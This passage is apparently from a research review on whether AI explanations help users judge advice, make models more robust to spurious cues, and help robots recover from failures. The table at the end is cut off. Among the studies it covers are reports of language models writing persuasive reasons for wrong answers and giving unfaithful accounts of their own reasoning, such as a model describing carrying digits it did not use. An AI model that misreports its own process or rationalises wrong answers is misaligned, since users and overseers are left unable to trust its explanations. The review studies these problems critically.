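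They also sorted the explanations by logical validity, meaning whether the stated reasons would support the verdict if they were true. Invalid explanations of wrong verdicts were less persuasive than valid ones, which fits Kim and colleagues' result on contradictions. A reader can tell from the explanation alone that a conclusion doesn't follow, but needs outside knowledge to tell that a premise is false.

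People who trusted AI less were less affected by wrong verdicts, but their level of trust did not significantly change how much the added reasons swayed them. The experiment used only 28 headlines, and the researchers had picked the best of several explanations for each. Typical explanations from GPT-3 would probably have been less convincing, though explanations from current models may well be more convincing.

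Letting people ask for the explanations they want doesn't necessarily help either. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) gave 306 people profiles of loan applicants, listing details such as income, loan amount and credit history. Participants decided whether each applicant was creditworthy, then received an AI system's advice and could change their minds. Some could explore explanations of the advice on a dashboard, and others could get them through a conversation. The explanations included which details had most influenced the advice and the smallest change to the profile that would have reversed it.

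People who used the conversation understood the system somewhat better and trusted it more. But users of both versions clearly relied on it too much, and more so when a language model ran the conversation. He and colleagues suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they understand something much better than they do. The explanations in this study came from methods designed to analyse the system's predictions, whereas ChatGPT had only written arguments for Theta's answers. People can therefore rely too much on a system even when a language model hasn't made up the reasons to fit an answer.

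### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a more hopeful account of results like these. They argue that people weigh effort against reward, not always consciously, when choosing whether to accept an AI's answer, check it or do the task themselves. An explanation therefore reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

Suppose that an assistant is right 80% of the time and a right answer earns the user 50 cents. A user who accepts every answer earns an average of 40 cents per question. Checking every answer perfectly would raise that to 50 cents, so checking is worthwhile only if the user values the effort at less than 10 cents per question. If a right answer earned only one cent, checking would gain a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone would check.

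This could explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit. In one that Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed ingredients whose calories they had to estimate and add up.

To test the account, the researchers used mazes with four exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in some conditions an explanation showed the path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The AI was right about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies. Across five studies with 731 people, the researchers varied how much effort checking took and the reward for it. They measured over-reliance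 as the percentage of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | The path reduced over-reliance in large mazes, but not in small or medium ones |
| 2 | Path highlighted on the maze or written out ("left, up, right") | Over-reliance was lower with the highlighted path, and the written path was no better than none |
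| 3 | How obvious the path made a mistake, in large mazes | People accepted no wrong suggestions when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 | Payment of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | Over-reliance was lower with the higher payment |
| 5 | Difficulty of the maze and of the explanation | People put a higher value on explanations that were easier to follow, and on explanations of harder mazes |

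These results fit the account well, with one exception. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that the path would also help in medium mazes, but it did not clearly help there. They suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough, which may be right, but the account doesn't specify in advance how hard a task has to be. The complete absence of over-reliance in Study 3 is also less certain than it sounds, because only 15 people saw the blue paths and each got only a few wrong suggestions.

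A low rate of over-reliance doesn't by itself show good judgement, since people who reject every AI answer never over-rely. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticises research on using explanations to check AI decisions because it measured only over-reliance. In Study 1, however, the path also raised people's overall accuracy in large mazes. The AI was right four times out of five, so people could hardly have improved just by becoming more suspicious of it.

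The main doubt is how many explanations can be checked as easily as a path through a maze. Anyone can see whether the path reaches an exit without crossing a wall, and if it does, the exit is right. The researchers also made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake, whereas nine of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained no contradiction. Even the figures for Brazil and South America would not have helped a reader if the wrong populations had matched the wrong answer.

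As with the maze, some explanations from language models help readers check the answer. A short proof can settle a mathematical question for a reader who can follow each step, and a quotation with a link can settle what a document says. But the effort of checking depends on the reader. One of the five groups in Palod and colleagues' experiment saw a full reasoning trace for every problem, but most people in it would probably have struggled to verify the chemistry. Everyone could open Theta's sources, but people who did so spent an average of 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 for those who didn't. The extra time may be why most people didn't open the links, since they earned a fixed $3.75 for taking part.

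### Fitting the explanation to the user's trust

An assistant could also adapt its explanations to the reader. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with laypeople who answered science questions and with doctors who diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the assistant's answer and its stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned which answer was right and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

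Doctors' latest trust rating strongly predicted whether they accepted the assistant's next diagnosis. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the assistant give reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8, and no explanation in between. Most of their experiments used a simulated assistant, but one experiment with the science questions used a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B. In that experiment, 30 people received the adapted explanations and 30 received none. The table covers only moments of low or high trust, and the first two rows count only problems on which the participant initially disagreed with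 the model.

| | No explanations | Adapted explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

With both kinds of moment combined, the acceptance gap rose from 16.5 to 31.8 points. So the explanations helped people tell which advice to take, besides making distrustful people more likely to accept advice and trusting people more likely to reject it.

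Always giving the same kind of explanation worked less well in the simulated experiments. Always giving supporting reasons made the doctors' decisions less accurate than giving no explanations. When the assistant was overconfident, always giving reasons for doubt made people with high trust do worse too. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine such reasons less closely when they always appear, which would also be a problem for an assistant that always argued both sides.

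Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In the experiment on supporting reasons, participants had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer, to encourage them to read the explanation. In another experiment, a 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. For people with low trust, a 10-second message that the AI was thinking made little difference, so the content of the supporting reasons probably mattered to them.

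The comparison at moments of low or high trust has another weakness, because trust changed during the session, partly in response to the explanations. People with low trust in one group may therefore not have been comparable to those in the other. But in two of the simulated experiments, people who received both kinds of adapted explanation also made the best decisions over the whole session.

Outside an experiment, users rarely tell an assistant how much they trust it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each session, such as how often the assistant had recently been right. The best method's estimates correlated only moderately with participants' own trust ratings (0.51), and no method reliably identified moments of low or high trust. Participants also found out the right answer after every question, whereas most users don't and so have less to base their trust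 on.

Even an accurate measure of the user's trust would not be enough to decide when an assistant should give reasons for doubt, because high trust is sometimes justified. The simulated assistants were right 64% or 71% of the time, so a trust rating of 9 or 10 was probably too high. If an assistant is right 98% of the time, the same rating may be fair, and nearly all its reasons for doubt would be arguments against right answers.

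## Does training or prompting a model to explain itself make it more robust?

An explanation might also help the model that writes it. The SHREC team wrote that rationales are well known to make models more robust, and both studies they cited for this claim tested language models on written questions. Robustness here therefore means the model's robustness, not a robot's recovery from failure.

### Why giving reasons might help

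Most training data pair each input with the right answer without explaining why it is right, so a model can learn any rule that happens to fit. Models often learn the wrong rule in *natural language inference*, a task in which they read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) searched a widely used training set for this task and found 3,496 features that were statistically linked to an answer. The strongest was word overlap. If at least 80% of the words in the second sentence also appeared in the first, the second was much more likely to follow from it. The word "sleeping" was linked to contradiction, presumably because people who had to invent a false description of an active scene often wrote that someone was asleep.

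A model that relies on word overlap will conclude that "the boy chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the boy". A person explaining the right answer would point out who chased whom. Training a model to write such explanations is meant to teach it to check this too. But the model could instead learn to choose answers by word overlap and, separately, to write sensible explanations to go with them.

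### Rationales after the answer

Ross and colleagues trained six models with 140 to 774 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. For comparison, GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion. They trained each model to give either the answer alone or the answer followed by a rationale, using rationales that people had written. The tasks were natural language inference, with 1,000 to 100,000 training examples, and multiple-choice commonsense questions, with 1,000 to 7,598.

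The researchers then tested the models on questions where shortcuts fail. The table shows results for one model, BART-large, after training on 1,000 inference examples. For the last column, the researchers shuffled the rationales so they no longer matched the questions.

| Test | Answers only | Change with rationales (points) | Change with shuffled rationales (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary questions | 84.6% | +1.1 | −0.6 |
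| Questions edited to change the right answer | 71.2% | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| Questions on which shortcuts give the wrong answer | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| HANS, a set designed to expose reliance on word overlap and similar shortcuts | 50.2% | +0.4 | +0.9 |

Real rationales helped a little on most of these tests. On HANS, however, the model did no better than chance (50%) with or without them. The rationales had not stopped it from using the shortcut that best illustrates why they should help.

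With more training data, the effect often reversed. On the inference task, rationales made every BART and GPT-2 model except BART-large less robust by several measures. The two T5 models did worse on HANS with every amount of data, although the larger one improved on another measure. Results on commonsense questions were mixed, and most gains were within the margin of error. Within each family, rationales usually helped the larger model more or hurt it less.

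Ross and colleagues conclude that making a model explainable can make it less robust. They don't establish why more data made rationales harmful. Rationales may add a lot when the model has only 1,000 answers to train on, but little once 100,000 answers have taught it most of what it can learn. Writing rationales would then be mainly an extra task for a small model to learn.

The kind of rationale also mattered. On commonsense questions, rationales explaining why the right option was right raised BART-large's score on the ordinary test by 2.2 points, while rationales explaining why the other options were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points.

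### Explanations before the answer

The other study that the SHREC team cited, *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023), was more favourable. The researchers planted shortcuts in the training data instead of relying on ones already there. To train a model to recognise offensive posts, for example, they could select 500 offensive posts that all mentioned a username and 500 inoffensive posts that did not. A model could then get every training example right just by looking for the "@" sign. They then tested the model on posts selected without this pattern.

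They did this with several cues, such as the length of the text or whether its first noun was plural. For each of four tasks, they trained one version of GPT-3 to give only the answer and another to write an explanation first. The table shows average accuracy on the test questions.

| Task | Answers only, no planted cue | Answers only, planted cue | With explanations, no planted cue | With explanations, planted cue |
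| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge whether a claim is true | 84.2% | 69.1% | 85.0% | 79.1% |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 91.6% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Choose the more plausible sentence | 97.0% | 91.9% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Judge whether a post is offensive | 79.0% | 67.9% | 75.0% | 70.4% |

On the first two tasks, explanations clearly protected the model. After training on data with a planted cue, it scored 10 and 13 points higher with explanations than without, and its answers followed the cues much less closely. On the other two tasks, the differences were −0.2 and +2.5 points, which could easily be due to chance with 500 test questions.

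Ludan and colleagues report larger benefits because they measure how far accuracy falls from its level without a planted cue. Explanations reduced this drop by 6.5 points on offensive posts, but 4.0 of those points came from the model with explanations starting at a lower accuracy. For a developer choosing between the two methods, accuracy with the cue present matters more.

The benefits also depended on how reliably the cue predicted the answer. In the main experiment, it always did. When the researchers weakened one cue on the inference task, explanations helped only if its correlation with the answer was above about 0.8. With no planted cue, explanations lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points on three of the four tasks. A developer who adds explanations to a fairly clean dataset may lose a little accuracy without any benefit.

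### How both results can be true

Model size is one of several differences that could explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. GPT-3 was more than 200 times the size of Ross and colleagues' largest model. Ludan and colleagues also tested smaller models, and those results fit the earlier study well. The smallest GPT-3, with 2.7 billion parameters, gained only 1.8 points from explanations when there was a planted cue and lost 13.2 when there wasn't. Explanations made the base versions of T5 and BART rely less on the cues but did not raise their accuracy.

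Ludan and colleagues also used 1,000 training examples throughout, the smallest number that Ross and colleagues tried and the one at which rationales were most likely to help. The cues in Ludan and colleagues' experiments were stronger than most natural ones, such as the word "sleeping", which is a useful but far from perfect clue to the answer.

The order of answer and explanation may also matter. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the answer can't influence that answer. It can help only by changing what the model learns during training. An explanation that comes first becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its answer. Ross and colleagues put the answer first because earlier research had found that this order worked better for trained models. The two studies differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell from them how much each difference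 contributed. To isolate the effect of order, an experiment would have to train the same model in both orders, with the same data and cues.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025), a study of image classifiers, supports the idea that reasons help most when data are scarce. Tao and Shokri trained models to distinguish simple drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round ones. Some models also learned from marks showing which part of the head mattered. They then tested the models on the triangles and circles alone. With 50 training drawings, accuracy was 58.7% without the marks and 77.2% with them. With 1,000 drawings, it was 84.6% without the marks and 91.6% with them.

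These classifiers could not write explanations, so learning from human reasons can make a model more robust without enabling it to explain itself. Ross and colleagues found that a model can also learn to write rationales and become less robust. The SHREC team's claim is about the ability to state good reasons, which is separate from learning from them.

### Do the reasons have to be good?

Ludan and colleagues found that even irrelevant explanations improved accuracy, which should not happen if explanations help only by directing a model to the right features. When they replaced each explanation with one written for a different question with the same answer, accuracy still rose by an average of 2.9 points over training without explanations, compared with 10.3 points for the proper ones. They suggest that the extra text may distract the model from the cue. Another possibility is that the replacements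 still contained useful information, because explanations of true claims may be worded differently from explanations of false ones.

In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) found something similar with a newer 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it to rate conversations for qualities such as naturalness, using ratings and explanations from other language models. Explanations improved the results in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. They also usually helped when the test conversations came from a different source than the training data. For example, adding explanations to the training of a model on film dialogue cut its error on product questions and answers by more than half.

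Random words taken from the real explanations also improved the ratings, though less than the explanations themselves. Words picked at random from a dictionary helped little. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra text acts as *regularisation*, meaning anything in training that stops a model from fitting its examples too closely. This may be part of the reason but can't be all of it, because Ross and colleagues' shuffled rationales made BART-large worse on most tests. In all three studies, the real explanations did best overall. Shah and colleagues planted no misleading cues, so their results show better ratings of unfamiliar conversations but not resistance to a particular shortcut.

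### Explanations in the prompt

Developers can also add explanations to the solved examples in a few-shot prompt, without further training, so that the model writes both an explanation and an answer for a new question. In early tests, Ye and Durrett (2022) found that this improved accuracy only slightly to moderately for three of the four models (*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*). The explanations sometimes misstated the facts of a short passage or didn't support the model's answer.

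*Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations in the prompt help models answer questions designed to defeat shortcuts. Each of five models got eight examples, with either no explanations, explanations written by people, or explanations written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote its explanations either with a few human-written ones to imitate or with none. The table shows average accuracy, which includes results on two sets of ordinary questions.

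| Explanations in the prompt | Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B | Vicuna 30B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.3% | 59.8% | 61.4% | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| Written by people | 53.5% | 59.3% | 59.8% | 57.7% | 66.2% |
| Written by ChatGPT without human examples | 46.4% | 58.1% | 58.8% | 48.1% | 66.0% |
| Written by ChatGPT with human examples | 57.1% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.6% | 69.7% |

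When ChatGPT had human examples to follow, its explanations helped all five models and raised accuracy on HANS by 3.6 to 7.6 points. But explanations written by people made three of the models worse, and explanations ChatGPT wrote without examples made four worse.

The researchers traced the poor results to style. Models that saw human explanations tended to repeat the question in their own explanations. In one case, Zephyr wrote that if none of them supported her, then one of them did not support her. The explanations ChatGPT wrote without seeing examples were too long, and models that imitated them contradicted themselves. Shorter explanations raised Mistral's average from 46.4% to 56.2%. People mostly preferred ChatGPT's explanations to human ones, so their preferences did not reliably predict which explanations would help a model. GPT-3.5 did worse with explanations that didn't match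 their examples than with no explanations.

More capable models benefit less consistently from a single explanation. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) repeated the approach with models including GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.6% on one set of difficult inference questions but fell from 88.1% to 86.4% on another, HANS. The paper also tested having models explain every possible answer before choosing one. For each of five models, this beat both a single explanation and no explanation on at least six of eight sets of misleading questions.

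The clearest gain for GPT-4o was on PAWS, a test of whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. The sentences in each pair share most of their words, so word overlap is again misleading. Accuracy was 65.2% without explanations, 63.8% with a single explanation, and 70.9% with an explanation for each possible answer. On ordinary pairs, however, explaining each answer lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 78.9%. The accuracy figures alone don't show whether GPT-4o compared the sentences more carefully or just became more likely to answer that they differ in meaning.

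### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models write a trace before they answer, even without worked examples, so the trace can affect the answer. The rationales in Ross and colleagues' models could not. But the trace may also contain shortcuts. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary training on reasoning tasks does not distinguish examples that teach a model to reason from those it can get right by matching keywords to answers.

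Models can also skip steps when a question allows it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studied small models trained on sums of the form (a − b) × c. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever a and b are. The models relied less on the intermediate step when they could use such a shortcut. This is harmless in arithmetic, where the shortcut is valid, but the same habit would be harmful with word overlap. The model's explanation may also leave out the shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using memorised patterns, then reported that it had added the digits and carried the one. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses the term *shortcut reasoning* for when a model writes plausible steps but gets the answer right only while a hint is present.

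Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) write in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that longer reasoning generally makes models more capable and more robust. They found that it did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic problems, including a set with irrelevant information added. They then looked for tasks where it did. In one, the model has to count the fruits when you have an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the prompt also contains as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities.

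Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all. When told to reason for longer, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% on the version with probabilities and about 80% on the version with irrelevant computer code instead. Accuracy fell because, according to its traces, the model sometimes considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. With longer reasoning, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 held steady on the probability version and improved on the code version.

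DeepSeek-R1's results look much worse, but they are harder to interpret. With five irrelevant statements, its accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest. In that test, reasoning length was not fixed, so the model may have produced longer responses when it was already making mistakes. This drop did not appear when the researchers set the amount of reasoning.

Another task is closer to the original problem of spurious correlations. Models had to predict students' grades from information that included misleading features. When they reasoned for longer, some models shifted from sensible assumptions to features that seemed plausible but were wrong. Extra reasoning gives a model more chances to find a reason for an answer, and that reason may be bad. Including a few solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this shift.

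### Irrelevant and misleading text

Real prompts often contain material irrelevant to the question, such as an old conversation or a badly chosen search result. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added such text to 11 sets of questions and tasks and tested seven reasoning models. They report that average scores fell by about 9% to 80%. The worst results came from text written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

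The 80% figure exaggerates the damage. It is based on a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest scores, and the model's score on one customer-service task fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. Its ordinary average fell by about 45%, which is still a severe loss.

The effect also varied widely between tasks. Misleading text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition mathematics, but from 84.0% to 33.0% on questions that required combining facts from several documents. The second drop may be larger because reasoning alone doesn't always reveal which of two documents is wrong.

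These results show that reasoning models can be fragile, but they don't show that reasoning is the cause, because the researchers didn't compare each model with its reasoning switched on and off. In prompts with added text, accuracy declined as reasoning grew longer, but models may again have written more when they were confused. Newer models have since replaced all seven and may be less fragile.

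Lee, Jo and colleagues also tried to train models to use better reasons. They rewarded a model for right answers and for identifying the helpful information in its reasoning. This is close to the original hope for rationales, except that the reward applies directly to what the model bases its reasoning on. The table shows the average scores of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the same harmonic scale.

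| Added text | Before training | Reward for right answers | Reward for right answers and helpful information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random document | 35.7 | 38.1 | about 45 |
| Random conversation | 34.8 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Misleading text | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |

(The paper gives 55.5 for the top right-hand figure, but its individual scores produce an average of about 45.)

The reward for helpful information raised the average score in every row. With random documents, most of its benefit came from one set of reasoning puzzles, where the score rose from 15.9% to 33.4%. With misleading text, rewarding right answers alone produced 6.9 of the 8.8 points gained, so most of that improvement came from practice at answering questions despite distractions. The reward for helpful information added the other 1.9 points.

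## Does explaining a failure help a robot and its user recover from it?

When a robot fails at a task, for example by dropping a pot, an explanation could help it recover in two ways. A person could use the explanation to clear an obstacle or finish the job, or the robot's planning software could use it to choose what to do next. Each use needs separate evidence, because an explanation that helps a person may be useless to the software.

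### Telling a person what went wrong

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested what a robot should tell people with no technical training. They recruited 80 people online and showed them simulations of a robot trying to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Participants first watched six failures without any explanation. They then watched twelve more with one of five kinds of message, and each time had to name the cause and a remedy. The researchers left out ten people who had made no mistakes on the first six, assuming that they were not novices, and analysed the answers of the other 70. If the robot couldn't find an object because something was hiding it, the messages were roughly these:

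| Condition | What the robot reported |
| --- | --- |
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Action | It could not find the object |
| Action and cause | It could not find the object because the object is hidden |
| Action and history | It finished scanning, but could not find the object |
| Action, cause and history | It finished scanning, but could not find the object because the object is hidden |

People who heard the cause of a failure improved more at naming it than people who heard nothing or were told only about the robot's actions. The message contained the answer, so choosing a remedy is a better test. People who heard the cause also did better on that test than people who heard nothing, but Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over people whose messages left the cause out. Each cause also had only one right remedy, and participants saw their score after every failure, so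 they could learn which remedy went with which cause.

The fullest message was most useful for faults inside the robot, such as a software error, which people could not see. When the problem was visible in the room, none of the messages significantly improved people's choice of remedy compared with silence.

In a second experiment, with 41 people after the same exclusion, a small neural network wrote the fullest kind of message from data about the robot's state. The simulations were set in an office, but the network had trained only on the kitchen. Ten versions of the network averaged about 82% accuracy, and the researchers used the best one. Its messages helped people name causes about as well as the hand-written ones did. For remedies, the improvement over no message narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.060). Das and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of message worked equally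 well, but groups of 12 to 15 people are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

No participant in either experiment had to fix a failure. Someone who correctly answers that an object is out of reach might still move it to the wrong place.

### Helping a robot fill a shelf

Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 55 people help a real robot. Each worked with Baxter, a large industrial robot, to move 16 household objects from a table to a shelf in four rounds. The researchers arranged for Baxter to fail with nine of the objects, which did not fit its gripper, were too heavy, or belonged on a lower shelf that it could not reach. After each failure it shook its head, and usually also explained the problem and asked for help. If the person did not complete the task, it repeated the request up to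 five times. A hidden experimenter controlled the repetitions, according to *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (2023), an earlier paper on the study's design.

Three groups of 11 people heard explanations of the same length throughout. The table shows what Baxter told each group when it could not reach the lower shelf and how many people then put the object there in the last two rounds.

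| Explanation | Reason given | Request | Successes out of 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | None | Place it for me | 2 and 2 |
| Medium | The destination is out of reach | Can you place the object for me? | 5 and 4 |
| Full | It can carry the object, but the destination is out of reach | Can you place it on the part of the shelf that I can't reach? | 8 and 8 |

The full explanation also did better in the first round, when 20 of the 33 people who heard it succeeded, compared with 2 of the 11 who heard the short one. But it came with a fuller instruction. Khanna and colleagues think that people who failed may have put the object on the upper shelf, and only the full request made clear that this was wrong. The medium version comes closest to isolating the effect of the reason, because it gave the reason with hardly any extra instruction. Its results fall halfway between the others, so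 the reason and the instruction may each have helped. But with 11 people per group, the increases from two to five successes and from five to eight could both be due to chance.

For the other failures, more detail mattered less or seemed to do harm. When an object did not fit the gripper, everyone handed it over, whichever explanation Baxter gave. When an object was too heavy in the first round, 9 of 11 people succeeded with the short explanation, 6 of 11 with the medium one and 32 of 33 with the full one. The medium group also took longest. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a reason without a clear remedy can hinder people. If so, the effect was brief, because everyone in the medium group succeeded with heavy objects in the last two rounds.

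After each round, participants answered eight questions about how satisfied they were with the explanations. Their ratings did not differ significantly between levels of detail, even though people who heard the short explanation usually failed with the lower shelf. They may not have realised their mistake. Robot designers who relied on satisfaction ratings could therefore easily overlook a bad explanation.

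Two other groups heard full explanations in the first round and less detail later. The first group switched to short explanations in round two, while the second group's explanations shrank gradually. In the third round, both groups heard the short version, and 7 people in the first group and 5 in the second succeeded with the lower shelf. In the fourth round, 4 people succeeded in the first group, which heard the short version again, and 2 succeeded in the second, which saw only the head shake. (The paper's table appears to swap these two rounds, because the results described in its text fit only this order.) Khanna and colleagues conclude that people who have heard a full explanation once can manage with less later. The third-round results give this some support, but the fourth-round results suggest that a robot should not stop explaining altogether.

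### Putting the explanation into the next plan

An early system that used its own explanations to plan again was REFLECT, which Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, tested on household tasks. Suppose a robot has to boil water and drops the pot on its way to the stove. REFLECT handles the failure in five steps:

1. It converts the robot's camera images, sound recordings and internal data into text about objects and their positions, such as that the pot is in the gripper.
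2. It keeps only the important moments, such as when an object's position changes or a sound starts. At 36 seconds, the record shows that something dropped and that the gripper is empty.
3. It goes through the robot's sub-goals in order and asks GPT-4 whether each was achieved. GPT-4 answers yes for filling the pot, but no for putting it on the burner at 44 seconds.
4. It gives GPT-4 the record up to that point and asks for the cause. GPT-4 replies that the robot had dropped the pot eight seconds earlier.
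5. It gives a language model the explanation, the original plan, the current state of the kitchen and the goal, and asks for a new plan. It then replaces each step with the closest action the robot can perform.

If the robot achieved every sub-goal but still failed at the task, REFLECT looks for a mistake in the plan. In one case, the robot put the pot on the fourth burner and turned on the second. The new plan was to turn off the second burner and turn on the fourth.

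Liu and colleagues tested the system on 100 simulated failures, in which it had perfect information about each object's identity and state. They also tested weaker versions. One skipped the check of sub-goals, one used only the record from the end of each sub-goal, and one had a language model summarise the record. In the last comparison, the planner received no explanation. The table separates failures in carrying out a plan from mistakes in the plan itself.

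| | Execution: correct explanations | Execution: tasks completed | Plan: correct explanations | Plan: tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | – | 41.9% | – | 56.1% |
| No check of sub-goals | 46.5% | 60.5% | 61.4% | 64.9% |
| End of each sub-goal only | 76.7% | 51.2% | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Summary by a language model | 55.8% | 65.1% | 57.9% | 66.7% |
| Full system | 88.4% | 79.1% | 84.2% | 80.7% |

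Judging by the percentages, the robot completed 80 of the 100 tasks with explanations and 50 without, which is good evidence that the explanations helped. If the researchers removed only the explanation from the prompt, it still stated that the robot had failed, what it had planned to do and what the kitchen now looked like. In one example, a cup was blocking the coffee machine. With an explanation, the planner had the robot move the cup first, but without one it repeated the original plan.

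However, the explanation also gave the planner facts from the record that it otherwise lacked, such as when the pot fell. Giving the planner the record without an explanation would show whether it needed the reason for the failure or only the facts.

The weaker versions also show that a planner can recover after a bad explanation. Without the sub-goal check, only 46.5% of the explanations of execution failures were correct, but the robot completed 60.5% of the tasks. So in at least 14% of these failures, the robot must have recovered after an explanation that the human judges had rejected. The planner might have ignored those explanations or found something useful in them.

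All 100 cases were failures, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. Liu and colleagues also tested REFLECT's explanations on 30 failures by a real robot arm. It correctly explained 68.8% of the execution failures and 78.6% of the mistaken plans, but they did not report whether the robot could then complete its task. They acknowledge that REFLECT is less suited to failures of fine control, which its descriptions of objects and positions may not capture.

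A correct diagnosis doesn't help if the robot can't carry out the new plan. *Recover* (2024), a system that combines a language model with logical rules, often produced plans for a two-armed robot, although the simulated robot had only one arm.

### Training models on robot failures

REFLECT used a general language model, whereas Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, trained a vision-language model to recognise and explain robot failures. They made successful simulated demonstrations fail in seven ways, for instance by leaving the gripper open or choosing the wrong object. This gave them 49,000 training examples without the need to collect real failures.

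The larger version of AHA correctly judged success or failure in 64.3% of cases on REFLECT's real-robot recordings and 100% on a small simulated set. GPT-4o scored 55.4% on the real-robot recordings. The test sets may have consisted mostly of failures, since one of the untrained models scored 0% on the real-robot recordings. If so, a model that always reported a failure would have scored very well.

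Duan and colleagues then used AHA in three existing robot systems:

- In the first, its explanations helped a language model improve the scoring rules used to train a robot. Success was 22 points higher than with explanations from GPT-4o.
- In the second, AHA explained why simulated plans had failed and checked whether the final plan met the goal. Success was 37 points higher than with GPT-4o, which amounts to 11 of 30 trials.
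- In the third, it checked whether each step had succeeded, so that the robot knew whether to repeat it. Success was 5 points higher than with an earlier GPT-4 model.

These comparisons show that AHA's feedback was more useful than another model's. They don't show how much the explanations contributed, because no robot received only a verdict of success or failure. In the third system, the robot apparently used only the verdict.

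*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) introduces ARMOR, which revises its verdict and explanation over several rounds. The paper reports improvements over earlier methods of up to 30% in detecting failures and up to 100% in the quality of explanations, which a language model scored. These results measure diagnosis, and a robot may still fail to act on a correct one.

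*FailSafe* (2025) takes a more direct approach, in which a model takes control of the robot arm every ten steps, looks for a failure and, if it finds one, outputs a movement to correct it. This raised the average success of three robot-control models by 22.6%, 8.0% and 4.0%, with smaller gains for the models that were already fairly good. Because the arm received a movement rather than a verbal explanation, these gains are evidence that correction helps, but they don't show whether explaining the failure does.

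### A verdict or a reason?

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative of these newer studies. Its model, also called Guardian, writes out its reasoning before deciding whether a plan or an action is right. On three sets of real-world recordings, it judged 77% to 86% of actions correctly, compared with 77% to 80% for GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task. RoboFAC's model scored 25% to 54%.

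When Guardian detects a failure, the robot either plans again, with Guardian's reasoning as a hint, or repeats the action. It can do this up to three times. Pacaud and colleagues compared this with no checking and with two checkers that gave only a verdict, using ten simulated tasks and three real ones, such as stacking cups. In half of the real trials, someone moved or swapped objects while the robot was working.

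| Checker | Simulated tasks | Real tasks, undisturbed | Real tasks, disturbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
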